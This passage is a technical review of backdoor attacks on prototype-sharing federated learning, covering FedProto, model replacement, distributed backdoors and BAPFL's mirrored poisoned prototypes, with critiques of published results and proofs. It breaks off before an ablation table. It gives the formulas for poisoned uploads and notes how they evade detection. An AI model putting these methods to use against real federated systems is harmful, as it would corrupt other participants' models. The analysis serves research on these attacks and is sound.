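# Backdoor attacks on shared prototypes and embeddings in federated learning, and their limits

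## Background: what is shared when weights are not

In federated learning, several parties train models together while each keeps its own data. These parties, called clients, send derived quantities to a server, which combines them and returns the result. Usually these quantities are the weights of a neural network. Some systems instead exchange representations, which are vectors of features that a network computes from its inputs, either averaged over a class of inputs or one per record. A malicious client can tamper with whatever it sends, for example to plant a backdoor, a hidden association that makes other clients' models give a label of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Researchers have studied backdoors in shared weights at length. They have run far fewer experiments on shared representations, and the results depend heavily on how the system under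 attack works.

### Averaging weights, and where it fails

The standard procedure is federated averaging. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, break one round of it into three steps. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a group of $s$ clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the change in the weights, $u_i$. The server then adds the mean change to the old weights:

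$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{s}\sum_i u_i$$

The rounds repeat until training converges. Every client in the next round starts from $w_{t+1}$, so anything a malicious client gets into the average also reaches the other clients' networks, including the layers that predict the label.

The formula requires all the $u_i$ to have the same shape. Two networks with different numbers or widths of layers have weight vectors of different lengths, so their entries can't be matched up and averaged. *From Coordinate Matching to Structural Alignment* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that clients' networks differ in practice because institutions want their own designs and may be unable to disclose them, and because devices differ in computing power. Clients' data can differ as well. In the running example in *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021), one client has to recognise the handwritten digits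 2, 3 and 4 and another only 4 and 5. A single averaged model can perform badly for such clients even when their networks are identical.

One way round the problem is knowledge distillation, in which clients learn from each other's outputs on a common dataset. But someone has to supply that dataset, and it has to resemble the private data. Prototype sharing needs no common dataset. Each client summarises each of its classes by one vector, the mean of the features its network computes for that class, and sends only these vectors. For the digit dataset MNIST, Tan and colleagues count 50 numbers per class, compared with 21,500 parameters in the model. With 20 clients and the larger ResNet18 network on the image dataset CIFAR-10, their method transmits about 41,000 numbers per round, while federated averaging transmits 235 million.

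The vectors are small, but they can have a large effect on a client's model. On CIFAR-10 with five classes per client on average, clients training alone reached 58.64% accuracy in the same experiments, and clients exchanging prototypes reached 77.08%. That gain is a rough sign of how much influence the channel can have, and an attacker would use the same channel. But FedProto did poorly when Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *FedTGP*, ran it with eight different feature-extracting networks spread over the clients. It came last or second to last among the existing methods they compared on all four datasets.

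### One round of FedProto

Most later work on prototype sharing builds on FedProto or compares itself with it. FedProto splits the network of client $i$ into two parts. The feature extractor $f_i$ turns an input $x$ into an embedding vector $f_i(x)$, and the classifier $g_i$, made up of the final layers, turns the embedding into a label. The embeddings must have the same length at every client, but everything else about the networks may differ.

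The server opens a round by sending out the global prototypes, one vector $\bar P^{(k)}$ for each class $k$. Client $i$ then trains on its own data to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_S\big(g_i(f_i(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_k \big\| P_i^{(k)} - \bar P^{(k)} \big\|_2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the client predicts the right labels $y$ for its training data. The second is the alignment term. It measures how far the client's own class means lie from the server's, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The client's class mean is its local prototype,

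$$P_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D_{i,k}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{i,k}} f_i(x)$$

where $D_{i,k}$ is the set of the client's training samples of class $k$. When training for the round ends, the client uploads its local prototypes. The server averages them class by class, giving more weight to clients with more samples:

$$\bar P^{(k)} = \sum_{i\in \mathcal{N}_k} \frac{|D_{i,k}|}{N_k}\, P_i^{(k)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of clients that have class $k$, and $N_k$ is the number of samples of that class they hold in total. The server sends the new global prototypes to the clients, and the next round begins. The server receives only a vector and a sample count per class from each client. It has neither the images nor the feature extractor, so it cannot recompute a prototype to check whether a client was honest.

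Tan and colleagues print the last formula with a further division by the number of clients in $\mathcal{N}_k$, and Zhang and colleagues repeat it. The weights already sum to one, so with ten clients holding the class, the extra division would return a vector a tenth as long as the mean. It is probably a slip, because the convergence proof in the FedProto appendix uses weights that sum to one without the extra division. *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (2026) gives the plain weighted mean, and so do Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) in *BAPFL*, which presents what they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for prototype sharing.

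The alignment term also comes in two versions. The one above compares class means, so a client could in principle scatter its samples widely and the term would still be zero as long as their mean equaled the global prototype. Zeng and colleagues instead use the distance $\|f_i(x) - \bar P^{(y)}\|_2$ between each sample's embedding and the global prototype of its class, and the FedProto convergence proof uses a squared distance of the same kind. The two versions may differ little in practice. FedProto's algorithm recomputes the local prototypes for every training batch of 8 samples. If those prototypes come from the batch alone, a client with three to five classes averages only about two samples per class (arithmetic from the published settings), so pulling their mean toward the global prototype is close to pulling each sample toward it.

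The strength of the pull, $\lambda$, has to be tuned. Tan and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for MNIST and for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and $\lambda = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 on FEMNIST, the distance to the global prototypes kept shrinking, but accuracy rose sharply up to $\lambda = 1$ and then fell by about 6%. So a well-tuned client only partly matches the global prototypes.

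### How far the embedding spaces agree

In this protocol, clients never receive each other's feature extractors or classifiers. Only the alignment term ties one client's embeddings to another's during training. It directly affects only the feature extractor, because the classifier $g_i$ does not appear in it. The classifier changes only through training on the resulting embeddings.

Without this, the same coordinate can represent different things in two clients' networks. Two clients may both separate cats from dogs perfectly, one along the first coordinate of its embeddings and the other along the ninth. The average of their two cat prototypes then describes neither client's cats very well. Zhang and colleagues observed a related effect in FedProto when clients used different networks. The global prototypes of different classes lay closer together than the prototypes of the clients that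 separated the classes best.

Wu and colleagues made the point exact for embeddings and prototypes scaled to length one. Stack a batch of such embeddings as the rows of a matrix $\hat Z$, and the global prototypes of the same samples' classes as the rows of $\hat P$. Then

$$\|\hat Z-\hat P\|_F^2 \;=\; \min_R \|\hat Z-\hat P R\|_F^2 \;+\; 2\big(\langle \hat Z,\hat P R^{*}\rangle-\langle \hat Z,\hat P\rangle\big)$$

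where $R$ ranges over rotations and reflections of the embedding space and $R^{*}$ is the one that gives the best fit. The first part on the right is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation, so it concerns only how the classes lie relative to each other. The second part is the price of having to use the server's coordinates. It is zero only when no rotation would improve the fit. Wu and colleagues also collected the prototypes of all clients and measured how many dimensions they effectively spread over. The number was much higher for clients with different architectures than for clients with the same architecture, even when the latter kept separate weights.

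To see what this costs, they then held the rest of the system fixed and replaced only the alignment term, using one that compares the relations between classes and ignores the coordinates. With nine architectures on CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy by as much as 3.26 percentage points over the better of two coordinate-based terms. That is a real gain but not a dramatic one. Alignment in FedProto's style does seem to bring different networks into roughly the same space, at some expense to each. Tan and colleagues' own plot of MNIST embeddings fits this picture: samples of one class from different clients form clusters that are "close but separable". (The plot compresses many dimensions into two, so it is weak evidence about actual distances.)

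A common starting point probably helps too. For CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues started every client from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the clients' coordinates had something in common before the first round. Zeng and colleagues use a single feature extractor $\phi$ for all clients in their notation. In their FedProto experiments, this can only mean a common architecture, or at most a common initialisation, because the protocol sends no weights that would keep the extractors equal afterwards.

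Some systems share both weights and prototypes. In *FedHPro* (2026), for example, the participants use the same architecture, and the server aggregates their weights into a global model. A backdoor in such a system could spread through the weights, so a successful attack would give little evidence about whether prototypes alone can carry one.

### Two ways to predict

Once training is over, a FedProto client can label a new input in either of two ways. It can run its whole network and take the label that its private classifier scores highest:

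$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \big[g_i(f_i(x))\big]_k$$

Or it can ignore the classifier and use the nearest-prototype rule, which picks the class whose prototype lies closest to the embedding:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_k \big\| f_i(x) - \bar P^{(k)} \big\|_2$$

Tan and colleagues explicitly give the second rule, predicting by the closest prototype, and note that the global model in FedProto is a set of class prototypes, not a classifier. Their training loss still needs a classifier, however, and each client has one when training ends. Zhang and colleagues' FedTGP trains the global prototypes on the server instead of averaging them. They also predict by the closest global prototype and say that they follow FedProto in this.

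The two rules often agree, but not always. Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings have a single coordinate and that the global prototypes for "cat" and "dog" sit at 0 and 4. The nearest-prototype rule puts the border at 2, but a client whose own cat images have embeddings as far out as 2.5 may have learned a classifier with its border at 3. The nearest-prototype rule then labels an image at 2.5 a dog, while the classifier labels it a cat. The rules can also differ in which labels they can return. A client that has trained only on the digits 2, 3 and 4 has a classifier with no useful parameters for 7, but the nearest-prototype rule can return 7 if the server has a prototype for it.

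The choice of prediction rule matters a great deal for an attack, because the nearest-prototype rule uses the server's vectors at prediction time and a private classifier does not. Published accounts do not always distinguish the two rules. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure of older attacks to the private classifier, but in their theoretical appendix they assume that clients predict by the nearest prototype.

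### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives a label chosen by the attacker, the target label, when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The trigger can be artificial, such as a white square in the corner of an image, or a natural feature, such as the green cars that Fenaux and colleagues mention. In the basic attack on weight sharing, the malicious client trains its copy of the model on its normal data and on images that carry the trigger and the target label, then sends the resulting weights to the server. Without the normal data, accuracy would drop, and the other participants would notice or decline to deploy the model.

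Researchers therefore report two numbers, main-task accuracy and attack success rate. For example, suppose a digit classifier is tested on 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, with a white square as the trigger and 7 as the target label. If the model labels 960 of the clean images correctly, its main-task accuracy is 96%. A tester then stamps the square on the 900 images that do not show a 7. If the model labels 720 of these as 7, the attack success rate is 80%. Leaving out the real sevens is a sensible convention because a model that labels them correctly would otherwise count as partly backdoored. FLTest's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for a federated learning testing tool, defines the rate this way.

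A low attack success rate can arise without any backdoor. If the square confused the model so that it guessed evenly among ten digits, it would classify 90 of the 900 images as 7, a success rate of 10%. For a client that knows only five digits, the same guessing would give 20% if 7 is one of them and 0% if it is not. A success rate between 10% and 20% in a ten-class experiment may therefore reflect guessing rather than a backdoor.

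FLTest evaluates one global model, but prototype sharing does not produce one. Zeng and colleagues therefore test each benign client's model on that client's own test data and report the average. This is the right thing to measure, because the attacker wants to change other clients' models. But the average does not show how the errors are distributed across clients. A rate of 50% could mean that every client's model misclassifies half of the triggered images, or that half of the clients' models misclassify all of them.

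In vertical federated learning, parties share embeddings rather than prototypes. They hold different features of the same records, as a bank and a retailer might for the same customers, and each sends an embedding of its part of a record to the party that holds the labels. The attacker's embedding goes directly into that party's classifier, whereas a prototype can affect a client's private classifier only through that client's training. Experiments in both settings should be judged by whether a manipulated representation changes the label that another party's classifier gives to a triggered input.

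## Ordinary backdoors against prototype sharing

Zeng and colleagues tried two well-known backdoor attacks on FedProto before designing their own. Both attacks come from research on shared weights, and both did much worse when clients exchanged only prototypes. How much worse depends on which published figures one uses, and the reason is less settled than the paper suggests.

### The set-up

Zeng and colleagues ran their experiment ten times on each of MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, and report averages. All 20 clients train in each of 200 rounds. Each client holds about five of the ten classes, with about 100 training samples per class, and both numbers vary between clients. In each round, a client makes one pass over its data in batches of 4, with the alignment weight $\lambda$ set to 1. The design is close to that of Tan and colleagues, but the CIFAR-10 clients use a small convolutional network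 instead of FedProto's pretrained ResNet18, so their clean accuracy is lower, at 60% to 66%.

The attacker controls 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the clients, which gives attack rates of 10% to 40%. It decides what those clients train on and what they upload, but it can't change the server or the other clients. Each compromised client minimises a mixture of two classification losses,

$$\mathcal{L}^* = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}$$

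where the second loss is small when the client's own network gives triggered images the target label. With $\alpha = 0.75$, three quarters of the weight falls on the backdoor.

The target label depends on the image's true class. An image of class $y$ has the target $9-y$, so a triggered 2 should be classified as a 7. Because no digit is its own target, every triggered test image can be counted in the success rate, which is reported as an average over the benign clients.

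### Model replacement and the distributed backdoor

The basic attack on weight sharing does poorly when many clients take part. The other clients' updates cancel most of the malicious contribution, and the shared model soon forgets the rest. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, got round this with model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ from the current shared model $G$, and then exaggerates the difference before sending it:

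$$\tilde L = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G) + G$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. The server multiplies each update by $\eta/n$, which undoes the attacker's scaling. Near convergence the benign updates roughly cancel each other, so the new shared model is approximately $X$. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the scaling factor was 100. Accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% immediately after one malicious submission, then declined gradually over the following rounds.

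The distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, splits a trigger among several clients. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a trigger into, for example, four small bars, and had each attacker stamp only its own piece on its training images. At test time they used the whole pattern. No attacker had trained on the whole pattern, but the shared model responded to it more strongly than to any single piece, because averaging had combined the attackers' updates in one network.

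FedProto has no shared network, and its clients send no weight updates. Zeng and colleagues do not say what model replacement scales instead, but the prototype is the natural candidate. About ten clients hold any given class in their set-up, so each has roughly a tenth of the weight in that class's average. A single client would therefore have to move its own prototype ten times as far as it wants the global one to move (arithmetic from the published settings). DBA carries over less well than model replacement, because each attacker's network learns one piece of the trigger and the server, which receives only class means, never combines the pieces.

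### Two sets of results

In the experiment that motivates their paper, Zeng and colleagues ran a standard backdoor attack on MNIST under both protocols. With shared weights the attack success rate stayed above 80%. With shared prototypes it reached only around 10% to 20%. Their main table, which covers model replacement and DBA against FedProto, has these success rates in percent:

| Dataset | Attack | 10% of clients | 20% | 30% | 40% |
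|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model replacement | 13.3 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 51.0 |
| MNIST | DBA | 38.5 | 42.4 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| FEMNIST | Model replacement | 13.7 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 28.5 |
| FEMNIST | DBA | 11.7 | 18.0 | 21.1 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 11.3 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 10.3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The two sets of figures don't agree. Both include MNIST, but only one of the eight MNIST entries in the table falls between 10% and 20%, and with eight attackers the rate passes 50%. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, though the motivating experiment may have used a plainer attack, without scaling or splitting. The claim that prototype sharing resists ordinary backdoors is fair for the CIFAR-10 rows but describes the MNIST rows poorly at high attack rates.

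The FEMNIST rows are also noisy. Model replacement reaches 34% with four attackers but drops to 19% with six, although more attackers should not weaken the attack. Since averages over ten runs can vary this much, a gap of a few points elsewhere in the table is weak evidence of a real difference.

A more serious gap is that Zeng and colleagues report no success rate for triggered images on models trained without an attacker, so the table does not show how much of each rate is due to a backdoor. A rough estimate for CIFAR-10 can assume a client that has five classes drawn at random, is tested only on those classes, and returns only those labels. If its model gets 35% of images wrong without a trigger and the errors are spread evenly, it will give the label $9-y$ to about 4% of all its test images. If the trigger made the model choose at random among the five labels, the figure would be about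 9%. The reported 10% to 14% is above both estimates, though not by much. It could come from a weak backdoor, or from a trigger that disrupts classification combined with uneven errors.

On MNIST the clean error rate is only 2% to 4%, so ordinary mistakes can't explain success rates of 40% or 50%, and the trigger must be changing the predicted labels. Even on MNIST, though, the attackers' prototypes need not be the cause. In the general attack set-up, compromised clients train their triggers for 50 local rounds, but Zeng and colleagues do not say whether the two baselines also used trained triggers. A trained trigger might push an image towards the target class even in a model that nobody has poisoned.

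### What the distributed baseline measures

DBA does better than model replacement on MNIST at every attack rate, but splitting the trigger may not be the reason. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that the usual comparison sets several attackers who each use a piece of the trigger against one attacker who uses the whole trigger, so it changes both the number of attackers and the splitting. They added the missing case, several attackers who all use the whole trigger, in 875 paired training runs with shared weights.

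Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every seed, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across configurations. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers made much less difference, changing the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning budget. Whether splitting helped or hurt depended largely on where the pieces were placed. Placing them close together, as in the original attack, brought no general gain, while placing them in the corners of the image worked better than the whole trigger on several datasets. In a reconstruction of the original scaled attack on CIFAR-10, one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers.

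So the rise in the DBA rows from 38.5% to 56.4% on MNIST is about what one would expect from more malicious clients, whatever their triggers look like. The table also can't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. DBA and model replacement have the same number of attackers at each attack rate, but DBA splits its trigger while model replacement scales its updates. The table has no row for the same attackers using the whole trigger without scaling, which would isolate the effect.

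The table also leaves out the property for which DBA is best known. Xie and colleagues reported that its backdoor lasts: on MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, it kept 89% success against 21% for a single attacker with the whole trigger. Attackers in the FedProto experiment take part in every round, and Zeng and colleagues give no results for a period after they leave. Lian and colleagues call success under continuing poisoning "exposure" and reserve "persistence" for what survives later benign rounds. By that standard the table measures exposure only. (Their own runs all use federated averaging and small image patches, so they don't show how splitting behaves when clients exchange prototypes.)

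### The untouched classifier and the missing classes

Zeng and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the private classifier, which they believe obstructs the attack because poisoned prototypes do not directly affect it. Their evidence is the gap between the two protocols in the motivating MNIST experiment.

The gap suggests that prototypes transmit a backdoor much less effectively than weights do, but it doesn't show that the classifier is the reason. Weight sharing also gives benign clients a feature extractor that has been trained on triggered images. In FedProto, a benign client's extractor is never trained on those images, and a class mean doesn't describe a white square. The extractor may never learn to respond to the trigger, in which case the classifier has nothing to block.

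One of the paper's plots favours this second reading. For one benign FEMNIST client under DBA, it shows that most of the trigger prototypes still lie close to the benign prototypes of their original classes. The extractor places a triggered 2 near the benign 2s, for example, so even a classifier with no resistance to the attack would label it a 2. The plot is limited evidence because it covers only one client and projects the prototypes to a few dimensions.

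Zeng and colleagues' other explanation is that many clients have no training samples of the target class, so their classifiers will hardly ever predict it, with or without a trigger. To test this, they gave every client samples of that class and repeated the attack. It succeeded more often at every attack rate.

The explanation predicts that result, but some increase would be likely even without an attacker. A client that had no sevens could not mistake a triggered 2 for a 7, and with the added samples it can. Running the same change with only honest clients would separate this effect from the backdoor's.

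Missing classes could still matter a great deal. If a client holds $n$ classes drawn at random from ten, and $y$ is one of them, the chance that it also holds $9-y$ is

$$\frac{n-1}{9}$$

which averages $4/9$, or 44%, when clients hold five classes on average. A perfect backdoor could then succeed on only about 44% of triggered images, as long as clients test on their own classes and never return a label they have not trained on (again arithmetic, not a published figure). A shared model trained on all ten classes has no such ceiling. A large part of the gap between the two protocols might come from this alone.

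But three of the MNIST rates, 49.9%, 51.0% and 56.4%, are above the ceiling, so at least one of the assumptions behind it probably fails in the experiment. The clients may not have held random sets of classes, or they may have predicted by the nearest-prototype rule, which can return a label the client has never trained on. In the second case, the measured predictions did not use the private classifier, so it could not have limited the attacks.

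### Pulling the target class towards the trigger

An attacker who wants to carry an ordinary backdoor through prototypes has an obvious plan. Images of 2 with the trigger should become 7, so the attacker includes their embeddings when it computes its local prototype for 7. The global prototype for 7 then moves towards the region where triggered images lie, and the benign clients' sevens follow it. The arithmetic of the average suggests that this will be weak. (What follows is reasoning from the protocol. No published experiment isolates it.)

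Let $\mu$ be the mean embedding of clean sevens, the same for all clients for simplicity, and let $\tau$ be the mean embedding of the attacker's triggered images. If triggered images make up a share $s$ of what the attacker averages into its prototype for 7, and the attackers have a share $r$ of the weight in the global average, the global prototype moves by

$$\Delta = r\,s\,(\tau-\mu)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the shift is a tenth of the distance to the triggered images. The attacker could increase it by claiming more samples than it has, since the server cannot check the count, or by sending an exaggerated vector, as in model replacement. Either would also make the upload easier to notice.

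Dilution weakens the attack, and the distance $\tau - \mu$ also shrinks as the attacker's own training succeeds. The attacker's classifier takes only embeddings as input, so to label triggered twos as 7, the network has to give them embeddings that the classifier maps to 7. The easiest way is to place them among the embeddings of clean sevens. This brings $\tau$ close to $\mu$, so the poisoned prototype is nearly the same as an honest one. The backdoor is then in the attacker's feature extractor, which FedProto never shares.

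The attacker could skip the backdoor training and average an honest extractor's embeddings of triggered twos into the prototype for 7. That would make $\tau - \mu$ large, but these embeddings lie near those of clean twos, so the prototype for 7 would move towards the clean twos as well. Clients that follow it would separate the two digits less well, which would lower main-task accuracy. The rule $9-y$ makes this worse, because the attacker also wants triggered sevens to be classified as 2 and so has to pull the prototype for 2 towards the sevens.

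Manipulated prototypes still influence benign clients. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the prototypes at rounds 80 and 160 of an attack, those of the benign clients had moved closer to the manipulated global one. But in an ordinary backdoor attack, the shared prototypes carry little information about the trigger. BAPFL, the attack Zeng and colleagues built in response, uses prototype sharing to move each class's global prototype away from the triggered embeddings.

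## Poisoned prototypes that push benign embeddings away from the trigger

BAPFL manipulates the prototype for 2, because the attacker's own training undermines any attempt to pull the prototype for 7 towards triggered images of 2. The same training helps the attack on the prototype for 2, because it moves the triggered 2s away from the clean ones. The attacker uploads a vector meant to shift the global prototype for 2 away from the triggered images, and the alignment term then draws the benign clients' clean 2s in the same direction. Zeng and colleagues expect this to leave the triggered 2s in a region where a benign model is less likely to label them 2.

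They call this half of BAPFL the prototype poisoning strategy. The other half trains the trigger itself.

### How the attacker builds its upload

The attacker stamps the trigger on its own images of a class and runs them through its feature extractor. It keeps the images whose embeddings lie farthest from the global prototype of their true class, and averages those embeddings into a trigger prototype $P_{tr}$. It then finds the point closest to $P_{tr}$ on the line that runs from the origin through the global prototype $\bar P$:

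$$P_{proj} = \frac{\bar P\cdot P_{tr}}{\bar P\cdot \bar P}\,\bar P$$

Going from $P_{tr}$ to this point and the same distance beyond it gives the mirror image of the trigger prototype:

$$P^{*} = 2P_{proj} - P_{tr}$$

The attacker uploads $P^{*}$ in place of its honest local prototype. It needs only its own data and network, and the global prototypes the server sends to everyone.

Choosing the farthest images makes the upload stronger, because the mirror image of a trigger prototype is as far from the line as the prototype itself. But distance is a crude measure of how much the trigger has affected an image. An oddly written 2 lies far from the global prototype with or without a white square in the corner, so the mirror image may partly depend on ordinary outliers of the class.

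### What the mirror image preserves

Let $g$ be the length of the global prototype, and let $u$ be the direction in which it points. The trigger prototype has a component $a$ along $u$ and a component $b$ at right angles to it, in some direction $v$. Then

$$P_{tr} = a\,u + b\,v, \qquad P_{proj} = a\,u, \qquad P^{*} = a\,u - b\,v$$

Only the sign of the second component changes. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and the cosine of the angle between each vector and the global prototype is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. With $g = 10$, $a = 8$ and $b = 4$, the trigger prototype is $(8, 4)$ and the attacker uploads $(8, -4)$. Each has length 8.94 and lies at an angle of 26.6° and a distance of 4.47 from the global prototype.

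Zeng and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because the mirror gives the attacker fine control over the direction and length of its upload, so it can move the global prototype without sending something conspicuous. But the server never receives the trigger prototype, so it can't tell whether an upload matches it. It can only compare the upload with what honest clients send, and the attacker chose its images because their embeddings are unusual for the class. If the honest prototypes for class 2 all lay within 10° of the global one, an upload at 26.6° would stand out.

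The mirror image can also have entries that no honest prototype could have. Many feature extractors end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and the average of such embeddings has no negative entries. In the example, the −4 would give the attacker away. (This is reasoning from the geometry. It doesn't apply to a system that reads out its embeddings before the ReLU, or has none there.)

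### When the distance grows

Theorem 1 in the appendix of Zeng and colleagues' paper states that the poisoned uploads move the global prototype farther from the trigger prototype. Their proof gives the reason in words, that the uploads are reflections pointing away from the trigger prototype, and then writes down the inequality without calculating either side. The calculation is short, and it shows that the inequality sometimes fails. (The derivation and the numerical examples below are not from the paper.)

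Suppose that the attackers have a share $m$ of the weight in the average and all upload the same mirror image, and that the benign prototypes average to the old global prototype. The new one is

$$\bar P_{new} = \big[(1-m)\,g + m\,a\big]\,u - m\,b\,v$$

Write $d = g - a$ for the gap between the global and trigger prototypes along $u$. The squared distance between them was $d^2 + b^2$, and it becomes

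$$(1-m)^2 d^2 + (1+m)^2 b^2$$

Subtracting the old value and dividing by $m$ shows that the distance grows only if

$$b^2(2+m) > d^2(2-m)$$

The mirror image moves the global prototype sideways, away from the trigger prototype, but also closes part of the gap between them along $u$. The overall distance grows only if the sideways movement has the larger effect. For $m = 0.1$, this requires $b$ to be more than about 0.95 times the size of $d$.

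With $g = 10$ and $m = 0.1$ again, the distance rises from 4.47 to 4.75 when $a = 8$ and $b = 4$, as the theorem states, but falls from 6.71 to 6.33 when $a = 4$ and $b = 3$.

The second case is possible but may not be typical. If the trigger prototype is as long as the global one, the condition holds at every angle up to a right angle. So the theorem can fail only when the lengths differ, as in the second example, where the trigger prototype has length 5. A trigger could cause such a difference by weakening the network's response to the rest of the image. Averaging scattered embeddings could also cause one, because the mean of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Zeng and colleagues' published results don't include the values of $a$, $b$ or $g$ needed to tell how often this happens.

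The theorem would be safer if it were stated in terms of angles. The mirror image always widens the angle between the trigger prototype and the global prototype, as long as the trigger prototype is off the line and the original angle is less than 90°. Even in the second example, the angle grows from 36.9° to 38.7°.

### From one round to two hundred

The theorem covers a single round, but the attackers upload in every round. Whether the small shifts add up depends on the benign clients. If the benign clients in the first example ignore the global prototypes, their own prototypes keep averaging to $(10, 0)$, and the distance to the trigger prototype levels off at 4.81 even if the attackers recompute their mirror image every round. If the benign clients instead reproduce each new global prototype exactly, each round starts from the shifted position, and after ten rounds the distance has doubled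 to 8.9. Both calculations keep the trigger prototype fixed. Real clients fall between these two cases because the alignment term pulls them towards the global prototype while the classification loss limits how far they move.

FedProto's convergence guarantee does not protect against this attack. Tan and colleagues show that a new set of global prototypes can raise a client's loss by at most $\lambda$ times the distance the prototypes moved. They bound that distance by assuming that every local prototype changes only through gradient steps on the client's feature extractor. An attacker who replaces its prototype with a mirror image breaks that assumption.

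The proof of Theorem 1 also simplifies the averaging by giving all clients equal weight and assuming that each contributes to every class, whereas clients in the experiments hold about five of the ten classes. At an attack rate of 10% there are two attackers. If each holds five randomly drawn classes and uploads prototypes only for those, both will lack any given class with probability 1/4. About a quarter of the classes would receive no poisoned prototype, and the attackers' share in the others would be roughly 10% or 20% (calculated from the published settings). Comparing results by class would therefore be a useful test. If the poisoned prototypes cause the backdoor, it should work much better on the classes that the attackers hold, but Zeng and colleagues report only averages over all classes.

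### Farther from 2 is not yet closer to 7

Even where the distance does grow, the theorem's proof establishes at most that a benign model becomes less likely to give a triggered image its true label. For the attack to succeed, the model must also choose the target label, which the proof doesn't cover.

Suppose the global prototypes for 2 and 7 are at $(3, 0)$ and $(7, 0)$, and the trigger moves every image's embedding up by 2, so a triggered 2 lies at $(3, 2)$. The attackers poison both classes and move both prototypes down by 0.5. The triggered 2's distance from the prototype for 2 grows from 2 to 2.5, but its distance from the prototype for 7 also grows, from 4.47 to 4.72. The border between the classes hasn't moved, so the nearest-prototype rule still labels the image a 2. To change the label, the poisoned uploads have to shift the prototypes relative to each other, but Theorem 1 treats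 each class separately.

The proof also uses the same trigger prototype for the attacker and its victims. The attacker computes this prototype with its own feature extractor, which it has trained on triggered images. A benign client's extractor has never been trained on such images, so it may place a triggered 2 among its clean 2s. If it does, training that moves the clean 2s will also move the triggered ones.

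### Two other ways to flip

Zeng and colleagues compare their mirror with two simpler constructions. One reflects the trigger prototype through the origin and uploads $-P_{tr}$. The other reflects it through the global prototype and uploads $2\bar P - P_{tr}$. They object that the first produces vectors that are easy to detect because they differ greatly from benign prototypes, and that the second gives no control over the length of the uploaded vector.

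For the example with $a = 8$, $b = 4$, $g = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, the three flips work out as follows (again a calculation, not a published result):

| | Uploaded vector | New global prototype | Distance to trigger prototype | Angle to trigger prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | (10, 0) | 4.47 | 26.6° |
| Mirror | (8, −4) | (9.8, −0.4) | 4.75 | 28.9° |
| Origin flip | (−8, −4) | (8.2, −0.4) | 4.40 | 29.4° |
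| Global-prototype flip | (12, −4) | (10.2, −0.4) | 4.92 | 28.8° |

All three move the global prototype sideways by the same amount, $m\,b$, and differ only in how they change it along its own direction. The mirror shortens it slightly in this example, the origin flip shortens it a lot, and the global-prototype flip lengthens it. The global-prototype flip also multiplies the distance by exactly $1+m$ for any $a$ and $b$, so Theorem 1 would hold for it unconditionally.

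If the distance in the theorem were what made the attack work, the global-prototype flip should come first and the origin flip last. The published success rates, in percent, give a different order:

| | MNIST, 10% of clients | MNIST, 40% | FEMNIST, 10% | FEMNIST, 40% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 87.1 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| Origin flip | 87.1 | 89.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
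| Global-prototype flip | 77.2 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 |

On MNIST with two attackers, the origin flip does as well as the mirror, even though it brings the prototypes closer together in the worked example. The global-prototype flip trails both by ten points. So distance alone does not predict success. The angle is a slightly better predictor because it ranks the global-prototype flip last, but it also ranks the origin flip ahead of the mirror, although the two perform equally well.

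The mirror has the highest success rate at all four attack rates on all three datasets, though on MNIST with two attackers it leads the origin flip by only 0.04 points. A pattern this consistent is probably not all noise. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% attack rate, the lead is about four points, which the geometry above doesn't explain. A gap that small could depend on how each flip interacts with the rest of the attack, because all these runs also use BAPFL's optimised triggers, which the attackers keep retraining as the global prototypes move. The comparison has no run with the same triggers and honest prototypes, so it can rank the flips but not measure how much any of them contributes.

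It also leaves the stealth argument untested, because Zeng and colleagues report main-task accuracy and attack success for each flip but not how often a server would detect the uploads. The mirror has no clear advantage in accuracy either. On MNIST with two attackers, main-task accuracy is between 97.7% and 98.1% for all three flips.

### Adding poisoned prototypes to the distributed attack

A better test of the prototypes is an ablation in which Zeng and colleagues add them to the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) and leave out BAPFL's trigger optimisation. The number of attackers stays the same at each attack rate, which avoids the confusion of splitting with extra attackers that Lian and colleagues found in earlier work on DBA. The table gives the success rate with poisoned prototypes in percent and, in brackets, the gain over DBA alone in percentage points:

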